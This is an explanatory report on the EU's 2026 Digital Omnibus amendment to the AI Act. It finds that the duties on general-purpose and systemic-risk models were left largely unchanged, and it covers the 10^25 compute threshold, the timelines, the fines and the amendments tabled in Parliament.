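# General-purpose AI models in the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI: what the November 2025 proposal and the 2026 law changed and left alone

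## The AI Act's rules for models and for systems, and the 2025 proposal to amend them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and directly binds companies and public authorities in every member state. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed amending it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. In EU usage, an omnibus is a single proposal that changes several existing laws. The proposal became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the amending regulation), which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

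The amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems that run on general-purpose AI models. It did not change the duties on the companies behind the most capable models. Those duties come from a separate set of rules in the AI Act, which covers models rather than systems.

### A model and the chatbot built on it

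Under the AI Act, a large language model such as GPT-4 is a model, roughly a very large collection of trained numbers that turns text into more text. A chatbot, which adds a chat window to the model, is a system. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*, a lawyers' guide to the Act, gives this example, which follows recital 97, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. According to the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

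The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the formal definitions. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems.

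"Significant generality" is vague, but Recital 98, cited in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, gives a rough guide of at least a billion parameters (the numbers set in training) and training on a large amount of data. A model that handles only images or only sound can still qualify if it is flexible enough. JD Supra points out that the Act doesn't define AI models in general, and its chapter on model duties covers only general-purpose ones. A narrow model, such as one that only reads X-rays, therefore falls under the Act's main requirements as part of a system.

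Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities, have extra duties. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models at the time. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold if their impact is comparable, based on criteria such as the number of users, and it can change the threshold as the technology advances.

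The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The European Commission reasons that the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply to them, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and have some kind of interface.

### What each set of rules attaches to

The rules for systems depend on how they are used. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, sorts systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, the next level, must meet strict requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes sorting job applications and scoring exams, or because it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law (Annex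 I), as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. The two lower levels carry light duties or none.

The rules for models apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later does with it. Suppose a software firm licenses a language model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is a high-risk system, so the firm must meet the requirements for such systems. Another firm puts the same model into an ordinary chatbot, which is not high-risk. That firm mostly has to be open about what the chatbot is, for instance by telling people that they are talking to a machine. The model's developer has the same duties in both cases. Broadly, it must provide documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and for a systemic-risk model it must also assess and mitigate risks.

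Most of these duties fall on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, for payment or for free. A provider of models can be based anywhere in the world. A "deployer" uses a system in its work, like the employer who buys the ranking tool. A "downstream provider" integrates a model, its own or somebody else's, into a system.

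A company that makes both the language model and the chatbot is therefore a provider of both and has to follow both sets of rules. The European Commission explains that a provider that integrates its own model into its own system and offers that system on the market has also placed the model on the market, so the model rules still apply. The exception covers only purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, do not affect people's rights, and do not involve a systemic-risk model.

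It is less obvious which precautions should apply to the model and which to the system. The Commission called this an important question for the code of practice, a voluntary document on how model providers can meet their duties.

### Who supervises whom

The AI Office, one of the two kinds of authority that enforce the Act, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 3, it is a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency. Every reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission, so the Commission holds any power the Act gives the Office.

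The AI Act originally gave supervision of most AI systems to national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on the market comply with EU law. Each member state has to name one of these authorities as its single point of contact for the Act, according to the glossary of Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Supervising models and systems separately works well enough when different companies make them. It is awkward when one company makes both, because a national authority then has to examine a chatbot whose behaviour depends largely on a model that is supervised at EU level. The amending regulation moved supervision of many such systems to the AI Office.

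### The original timetable

Article 113 of the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, with three exceptions (Springlex, *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, 2024).

| Date | What was to apply from then, before the amendments |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and general provisions; the banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models; rules on the bodies that certify high-risk systems; governance; most penalties |
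| 2 August 2026 | Everything else, including the requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the regulated products of Annex I |

Article 101, on fines for model providers, was not among the provisions that began to apply in August 2025. It fell under the Act's general application date a year later, so for that year providers had duties for which the European Commission could not yet fine them. The Commission gives 2 August 2027 as the date from which the Act applies to models already on the market before 2 August 2025, two years later than for newer models.

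When the Commission proposed its amendments, the duties for models had applied for more than three months, while the high-risk requirements were still most of a year away. The case for changing the Act was mainly about the high-risk requirements.

### The package of 19 November 2025

The proposal grew out of a wider campaign to cut regulation. In November 2024 the leaders of the member states called for a "simplification revolution" in their Budapest declaration, after reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta on the single market and Mario Draghi on European competitiveness. The Commission responded with ten omnibus packages from February 2025 on, according to a Council press release republished as *Artificial Intelligence* by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. They range from agriculture to defence, and the digital package is the seventh.

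The Commission published two omnibus proposals that day, along with a data strategy and a draft regulation on digital "business wallets" for companies, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. One omnibus proposal dealt with AI. The other dealt with data, privacy and cybersecurity law, including the Data Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the ePrivacy Directive and the NIS2 cybersecurity directive (Stevens & Bolton, *Council of the EU agrees position on EU AI Act streamlining proposal*, 2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that the AI changes were in a separate proposal because they had to be adopted quickly to extend deadlines that fell in August 2026.

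The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) opens by stating the Commission's aims. It wanted to make the Act's application "timely, smooth, and proportionate" and to lighten the burden on business without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the Commission, the preparations needed to apply the Act were late. Member states had been slow to designate their authorities and the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and there were no harmonised standards yet for the high-risk requirements. These standards are technical documents that a provider can follow to show that it complies.

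The evidence came from consultations. Three in the spring of 2025 drew 718 responses, a call for evidence in the autumn drew 513, and a panel of small and medium-sized firms drew 106. Most of these consultations covered the digital package as a whole or other digital files, so the totals are a poor guide to how many respondents had a view on the AI Act. Parliament and the Council still accepted the diagnosis. Recital 2 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to the same delays.

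The Commission's listed remedies mostly concerned systems. It wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, extend the lighter treatment of small firms to somewhat larger ones, and drop a duty to register certain systems that their providers consider not to be high-risk. General-purpose models appear in the list only as the basis of systems whose oversight would move to the AI Office. Another measure, which would allow the processing of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, extends to AI models of every kind. None of the listed measures would have relaxed the duties on systemic-risk models. This is consistent with the diagnosis, since those duties already applied and did not depend on national authorities.

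The Commission put the possible savings at roughly EUR 297.2 to 433.2 million and called the figures initial estimates. That is not a large sum when spread over the businesses and administrations of 27 countries, though the Commission also expected benefits it could not quantify, such as easier compliance. It estimated that its new tasks, mainly supervising more AI systems, would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could redeploy internally.

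The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares policy options before proposing a significant law. It argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and served rules on which politicians had already agreed, and that there were therefore no options worth comparing. A staff working document on costs and stakeholders' views took the place of the assessment.

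This is convincing for some of the amendments, such as a single application procedure for certification bodies, but much less so for the main ones. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that the negotiators chose fixed dates for the high-risk rules, brought back the registration duty that the Commission had wanted to delete, and restored a stricter test for the use of sensitive data. An impact assessment could have compared these policy options.

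### From proposal to law

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the directly elected Parliament each adopt a position on the Commission's proposal. Their negotiators then try to agree on a common text in meetings called trilogues, which the Commission also attends. Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text before their presidents sign it and it appears in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

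- 19 November 2025: the Commission published the proposal, COM(2025) 836.
- 13 March 2026: the member states' ambassadors adopted the Council's negotiating position, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*.
- 18 March 2026: Parliament's committees for the internal market and for civil liberties backed a draft position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The count is from Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*.
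- 26 March 2026: the full Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records.
- 28 April 2026: a trilogue broke up without a deal after about 12 hours, according to a Reuters report that longform.social (2026) relayed.
- 7 May 2026: the negotiators reached a provisional agreement. Some documents say 6 May, because the last session began that evening; Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) has the negotiators emerging at 4:39 the next morning.
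- 2 June 2026: the two committees approved the agreement by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).
- 16 June 2026: Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, in the count of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).
- 29 June 2026: the Council adopted the law in Luxembourg. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows that the item was on the agenda of a meeting of employment, social and health ministers.
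- 8 July 2026: the date that the regulation bears.
- 24 July 2026: the regulation appeared in the Official Journal, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported.
- 27 July 2026: it entered into force, on the third day after publication.

That is fast for the EU, where the AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The deadline was 2 August 2026, when the high-risk requirements would have started to apply without the standards meant to support them. The amending regulation met it with six days left.

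The dispute that held up the deal, which Parliament's lead negotiator Arba Kokalari called "a major battle", was about industrial products, not general-purpose models. Parliament wanted to move 12 product laws out of the AI Act's direct reach, Kokalari said in Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, but the Council accepted only one, the regulation on machinery.

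Support in Parliament fell between the two plenary votes. Abstentions rose from 23 to 174, while opposition barely grew. The totals alone don't explain why. Some critics thought the deal gave away too much, and Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported their charge that Europe was caving in to Big Tech. Kokalari, by contrast, complained that the Council had done too little to cut red tape.

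In a statement for the minutes, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Belgium supported the compromise but regretted the delay to the duty to mark AI-generated content. The Commission, in its own statement, welcomed the agreement but said that it was "deeply concerned" about two deadlines in 2027 by which it must sort out overlaps between the AI Act and product law.

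## The duties on general-purpose models that were left unchanged

Chapter V of the AI Act sets out the model duties in six articles. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models pose systemic risk. Articles 53 and 54 apply to providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. The amending regulation changed only one paragraph of the chapter, in Article 56 on codes of practice.

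### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out two routes into the systemic-risk class. A model enters if it has "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. This presumption spares the Commission from testing every large model, because the provider has to argue that its model does not belong in the class.

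Computation is only a proxy for capability, so a model below the computation threshold can still qualify as posing systemic risk based on benchmarks and other technical evaluations. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. According to the Commission, the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of users, scalability and the tools a model can access. Its examples of systemic risk include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and unintended problems in controlling autonomous models.

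The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The two weeks can therefore run out before the model is finished. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can usually tell that a training run will pass 10^25 operations before it does. Article 2(8) generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but the Commission considers that notification, documentation and risk assessment partly concern the development phase. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, it can designate the model once it finds out.

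A provider can contest the classification in its notification. It must show, with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", that although its model meets the condition, it exceptionally poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them and the model keeps its classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

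A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. Each request must give new reasons. The article does not expressly give this right to a provider whose rebuttal failed. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

On 18 July 2025, the Commission adopted guidelines on the scope of the model duties, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog of the law firm DLA Piper. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines.

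### What providers of general-purpose models owe

The European Commission's *Article 53* contains four main duties, which apply whether or not a model poses systemic risk.

The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluations. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. The provider hands over this documentation only when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

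The provider must also give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations under the Act. For example, a software firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants needs this information because it must document a system based on another company's model. Annex XII sets the minimum information required, and the provider can protect its trade secrets.

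The copyright policy must ensure compliance with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining (the automated analysis of large numbers of works) under Article 4(3) of the 2019 copyright directive. The last of the four duties is to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

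Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information on the architecture and use. Providers must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative, as the chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the 2024 text, defines the representative as a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations.

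These duties can also apply to companies that never trained a model from scratch. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further for its own purposes) may become the provider of a new model. The European Commission explains that the Article 53 duties should then cover only the modification. The firm could, for example, add information on its changes to the existing documentation.

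Providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Those who use neither must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. The amending regulation left Article 53 unchanged, so this rule still refers to an "approved" code of practice, although the regulation removed the Commission's power to approve one by implementing act.

### What systemic-risk models add

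Article 55 adds four duties to those in Articles 53 and 54. It uses a definition of systemic risk that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces: a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

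- Evaluation: the provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously.
- Risk assessment and mitigation: the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. The duty extends to risks that stem from the model's development.
- Incident reporting: the provider must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them.
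- Cybersecurity: the provider must adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure on which it runs. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards.

The duty to report incidents is a little awkward to apply to models because the definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems. AGORA's copy of the Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model provider may therefore have to learn of an incident from a company that uses its model in a system. The amending regulation did not change this definition.

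The timing of the risk assessment matters most for open models, because once the weights are public, users can remove safeguards and the provider cannot take the model back. The European Commission concludes that providers may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before releasing the weights.

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable and leaves most of the practical detail to the code of practice. As excerpted at activeMind.legal, it has the same fallback as Article 53, which requires providers who follow neither an approved code nor a European standard to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. The steps a company takes to comply can therefore change when the code changes, without any amendment to the law.

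### The articles that were amended, and those that were not

Article 1 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes all of the changes to the AI Act, in 43 numbered points. Sorted by chapter, they come to this:

| Part of the AI Act | Articles changed or added | Provisions on models left as they were |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1, 2, 3, 4, new 4a | Definitions of general-purpose model, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk |
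| II. Prohibited practices | 5 | |
| III. High-risk systems | 6, 10, 11, 17, 25, 27–30, 40, 42, 43 | |
| IV. Transparency | 50 | |
| V. General-purpose models | 56(6) | 51–55 and the rest of 56 |
| VI. Support for innovation | 57, 58, 60, new 60a, 63 | |
| VII. Governance | 64, 69, 70 | |
| VIII. EU database | None | |
| IX. Monitoring and enforcement | 72, 75, new 75a–75d, 76, 77 | 88–94 |
| X. Codes of conduct and guidelines | 95, 96 | |
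| XI. Delegated powers | 97 | The power to change the threshold |
| XII. Penalties | 99 | 101 |
| XIII. Final provisions | 111, 113 | 111(3) and 113(b) |
| Annexes | I, VIII, new XIV | XI, XII and XIII |

The list of amended articles does not include Articles 51 to 55. It also omits Articles 88 to 94, which govern how the Commission supervises model providers, and Article 101, which allows it to fine them. The only change in Chapter V is to Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

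The amending regulation does not change the definition of a general-purpose model or the annexes that list the contents of the documentation and the criteria for designating models. Changes to these could have altered the duties without amending the articles that contain them. A narrower definition, for example, would have freed some companies from Article 53. In Article 3, the regulation only revises the definition of a safety component and adds definitions of small and mid-sized companies.

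The November 2025 proposal would also have changed only Article 56(6) in Chapter V, and it did not touch Articles 88 to 94 or 101. The law firm Osborne Clarke marked the proposed changes in the text of the Act, so readers can easily check this. The Commission had not proposed any changes to the model duties, but some members of Parliament and some governments sought them during the negotiations.

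### The dates for models

The amending regulation changed Article 113, which sets the dates of application, and Article 111, on products already on the market, but left their provisions on models unchanged. In Article 113 it replaced points (a) and (c), on prohibited practices and high-risk systems, and added a point (d). It kept point (b), which made the model duties apply from 2 August 2025. In Article 111 it replaced paragraph 2, on high-risk systems, and added a paragraph 4 on marking AI-generated content. It kept paragraph 3, which gives older models until 2 August 2027.

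The Commission's power to fine model providers has no separate start date, so it still began on the general date of 2 August 2026. Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that day.

The European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" held during the intervening year, in which the AI Office received information from providers and pressed them to improve their handling of systemic risks. Most of the relevant providers had signed the code of practice. The Commission planned to continue these dialogues after 2 August 2026 and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

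The Commission also prepared to use the original articles while the amendments were pending. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), published in the Official Journal three days before the amending regulation, sets out how the Commission will evaluate models under Article 92 and conduct proceedings under Article 101. The Commission has since opened a complaints channel for companies that build systems on somebody else's model. The Commission explains that these companies can use the channel if they think the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55.

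### The power to move the threshold

The 10^25 threshold is the easiest of the unchanged rules to change, because the Commission can amend it by delegated act. Delegated acts let the Commission alter or supplement non-essential parts of a law, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council.

Article 97 governs these delegated acts. The amending regulation rewrote three of the article's paragraphs to add two powers, on product law and on certification bodies. The existing powers stayed on the list, including those in Article 51(3) on the threshold, Article 52(4) on the criteria for designation, and Article 53(6) on the contents of the documentation.

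The European Union's text gives the Commission these older powers for five years from 1 August 2024. The powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either institution can revoke them at any time. A delegated act takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. It can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

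Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts when they are necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission still has to judge when a change is necessary, and it is not obvious whether a threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, which could justify a lower threshold if the aim were to cover models above a fixed level of danger. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, a fixed threshold covers more models that are well behind them, which is a reason to raise it.

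Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that by the summer of 2025 France and Germany already wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission preferred not to tie the matter to its wider simplification of digital law. That probably helps explain why the threshold is missing from the proposal, since the Commission could change it without reopening Chapter V to Parliament and the Council.

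The Commission has been slow to do so. In October 2025 its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six reports on the regulation of general-purpose models, which covered the compute threshold among other subjects, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note then listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 and scheduled work on the systemic-risk criteria for later. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

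The number of models above the 10^25-operation threshold is partly an estimate, and different methods can give different counts. The research group Epoch AI looks at large releases by known developers, then searches benchmark results for models that score at least as well as the weakest model known to have passed the threshold. It checks Chinese rankings separately. In April 2026, Bertuzzi said that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

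*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts further ahead and estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The estimate is rough, but even 103 models would be a lot for a class meant to single out the most advanced. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use such thresholds must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

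### Mid-sized companies and their fines

The amending regulation lowered the cap on some fines for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The new Article 99(6a) limits these fines to a percentage of turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is *lower*. Article 99 covers infringements by operators of AI systems, among others, but fines for model providers come under Article 101, which the legislators did not amend. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine model providers of any size up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is *higher*.

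A mid-sized company with a turnover of EUR 100 million now faces a maximum fine of EUR 3 million for most infringements concerning its AI systems, where Article 99 uses the same percentage and amount as the rule for general-purpose models. For an infringement concerning its general-purpose model, the maximum is still EUR 15 million. The Commission's fines must be proportionate, so they may well stay far below that maximum. Still, the company's size is the same in both cases, so it is hard to use it to justify the difference.

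It probably matters little for systemic-risk models. The European Commission cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that training one cost tens of millions of euros, which is a large sum for a company of this size. It matters more for providers of smaller general-purpose models.

### One model, two release dates

Suppose a company outside the EU trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the systemic-risk threshold, and does not contest the classification. A release in the EU in June 2024 would have come before the AI Act entered into force, while a release in October 2025 would have come about two months after the model duties began to apply.

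Suppose also that the company behind the October release decided on a training run of this size on 11 August 2025. It would have had to notify the Commission by 25 August, weeks before the release.

| Duty | Model released in June 2024 | Model released in October 2025 | Dates after the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission (Article 52) | By 2 August 2027 | By 25 August 2025 | Same |
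| Documentation for authorities and downstream providers (Article 53) | By 2 August 2027 | From release | Same |
| Copyright policy and public training summary (Article 53) | By 2 August 2027 | From release | Same |
| Authorised representative in the EU (Article 54) | By 2 August 2027 | Before release | Same |
| Evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation (Article 55) | By 2 August 2027 | From development onwards | Same |
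| Incident reporting and cybersecurity (Article 55) | By 2 August 2027 | From release | Same |
| Exposure to fines for breaching these duties (Article 101) | From 2 August 2027, when compliance is due | From 2 August 2026 | Same |

An open-source licence would not help the company in either case, because the exception does not cover systemic-risk models. Most duties would start almost two years apart under the two release dates, and the amendments do not change this.

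The dates that apply to a model depend on when it was first released on the EU market. AGORA's copy of the Act defines "placing on the market" as the *first* making available of a model there. If a company released a model in the United States in June 2024 but not in the EU until October 2025, the dates for an October 2025 release apply. If it has sold the model in the EU since June 2024, later sales do not change the release date.

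The compliance deadline is harder to determine for updated models. The European Commission considers the different stages of a model's development to be one model, but also that fine-tuning can produce a new one. If the company released an improved version in October 2025, it would have reason to argue that this was still the June 2024 model and that it had until August 2027 to comply.

A higher threshold would change more for this company than the amending regulation did. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, the model would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The company would still have its duties under Articles 53 and 54, but Article 55 would apply only if evaluations showed that the model was among the most advanced, or if the Commission designated it. If the new threshold took effect before August 2027, the model released in June 2024 might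 never come under Article 55.

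## Amendments to the model duties sought in Parliament and Council

The European Parliament's (2026) joint committee report, published on 19 March 2026, contains 83 amendments to the Commission's proposal. None would have changed Articles 51 to 55, the fines on model providers in Article 101, or the dates for models in Articles 111(3) and 113(b). Parliament's legal affairs committee had wanted to exempt some models from the Act and narrow the definition of a provider, but the two lead committees adopted neither change. Their amendments on general-purpose models mostly concerned supervision or the help that model providers owe to the makers of high-risk systems.

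### Calls for a delay in 2025

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the model duties began to apply on 2 August.

The European Commission noted in its November proposal that the obligations for general-purpose models were "already applicable", so any later delay would have suspended existing duties. The main argument for postponing the high-risk rules was that standards were missing. This did not apply to general-purpose models, because their providers already had a code of practice. The Commission listed this code, along with guidelines and templates, among the steps that had made the Act's rules clearer.

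Agence Europe's *With its ‘Digital Omnibus’, Commission wants to reopen GDPR* reported that a leaked draft of the proposal, dated 31 October, would change the AI Office's powers, the use of sensitive data and the treatment of mid-sized companies, but mentioned no change to the model duties. The article also said that the AI Office would supervise all general-purpose models from the same supplier, but this seems to be a mistaken reference to systems built on their provider's own model.

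The higher computation threshold that France and Germany wanted did not require the omnibus, since the Commission can change it by delegated act.

Lobbying continued once the proposal reached the European Parliament. Members who draft a report or an opinion have to declare which organisations' input they used, and Parliament annexed these declarations to the committee report. The two lead rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, named the AI developers Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models. They also named civil-society groups and research organisations, including Access Now, European Digital Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society. Sergey Lagodinsky, who drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion, listed OpenAI. The declarations contain only names, so they don't show what any organisation asked for.

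### The draft report and the tabled amendments

Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP group, and McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, completed their draft report on 5 February 2026. It contained only the points the two could agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*. The main one was to replace the Commission's flexible start for the high-risk rules with fixed dates. European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus* lists the others, which concerned AI literacy, sensitive data, certification bodies, cybersecurity and sandboxes (supervised test environments). The list does not include the model duties.

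Members of the two committees then tabled 426 amendments, numbered 25 to 450. The dispute over dates that the European Outdoor Group describes was about high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, members proposed dates from 1 December 2026 to 2 August 2028. Amendment 399, which had nothing to do with models, used the exact text that FESI, the federation of the sporting goods industry, had drafted and sent to members.

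Amendment 95 would have allowed a delay only for obligations that depend on technical standards. This would have kept the dates for the model duties, since model providers can rely on a code of practice until there is a standard. Amendments 251 and 252, which related more directly to Chapter V, would have kept the Commission's power to adopt implementing acts under several articles, including Article 56 on codes of practice.

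If members also tabled amendments to Articles 51 to 55, these had failed by 18 March, when the two committees voted on the joint report.

### The legal affairs committee's exemptions

Parliament asked five other committees for an opinion. The budget and industry committees declined, and the transport committee sent a letter about transport. The legal affairs committee adopted 59 amendments on 24 February, by 18 votes to 6. The opposing votes came from the right-wing ECR and Patriots groups. The rapporteur, Lagodinsky, is a Green, but an opinion is the work of the whole committee, and Parliament's report does not record who proposed each amendment.

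The committee's Amendment 17 would have exempted AI systems and models that companies use only within their own group, provided they are not consumer-facing and do not affect end-users or other people. Only the Act's bans would still have applied to them. The Act already has a narrow exception for models in purely internal use, but the Commission reads it as excluding systemic-risk models, which the amendment did not exclude.

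Under Amendment 17, a company that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and used it only to test its own software could have argued that the model affects nobody outside the company. If the argument had succeeded, the company would not have had to notify the Commission, assess the model's risks or protect the weights from theft. This is a weak basis for an exemption, because someone can steal a model that has no customers. The committee may have been thinking of much more ordinary tools, since another of its amendments would have exempted very small firms from most of the high-risk requirements for systems they build for their own use.

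Amendment 20 would have narrowed the definition of a provider, which covers both models and systems. It would have excluded companies that fine-tune or adapt AI systems for a client with the client's own data, unless they substantially modify the system or change its intended purpose. The committee argued that the Act gives small firms "totally disproportionate" responsibilities by treating them as providers when they do this work on a client's servers. It said this pushes businesses towards the online fine-tuning services of large model providers, most of them outside the EU.

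It is unclear how much this would have changed for models, because developers fine-tune models and the exclusion refers only to operations on AI systems. A consultancy that further trains an open model on a hospital's letters could have claimed the exclusion if it delivered a finished system, but less easily if it delivered only the model. The amendment also did not settle who would become the provider instead. The problem was smaller for models anyway, because when a company modifies a model, the Commission already limits that company's Article 53 duties to the modification.

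### Deadlines for standards on models

The legal affairs committee also wanted the Commission to move faster on technical standards for compliance. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the Commission must ask the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems and, "as applicable", on the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Amendment 32 would have given it until 2 December 2027 to request the standards for models. In an accompanying recital, the committee complained that the Commission had unduly delayed.

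Amendment 33 concerned common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself under certain conditions. The committee wanted to change the Act's wording from "may" adopt to "shall" adopt, also with a deadline of 2 December 2027, for the high-risk requirements or, as applicable, the model duties. The existing conditions would have stayed in place, limiting the new obligation. A further amendment would have let Parliament, as well as member states, tell the Commission that a specification falls short.

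None of this would have added or removed any requirements in Articles 53 to 55, but it could have mattered a good deal in practice. Article 55 leaves most of the detail to the code of practice, and standards or specifications could have supplied some of that detail instead. A company that had built its procedures around the code might then have had to revise them.

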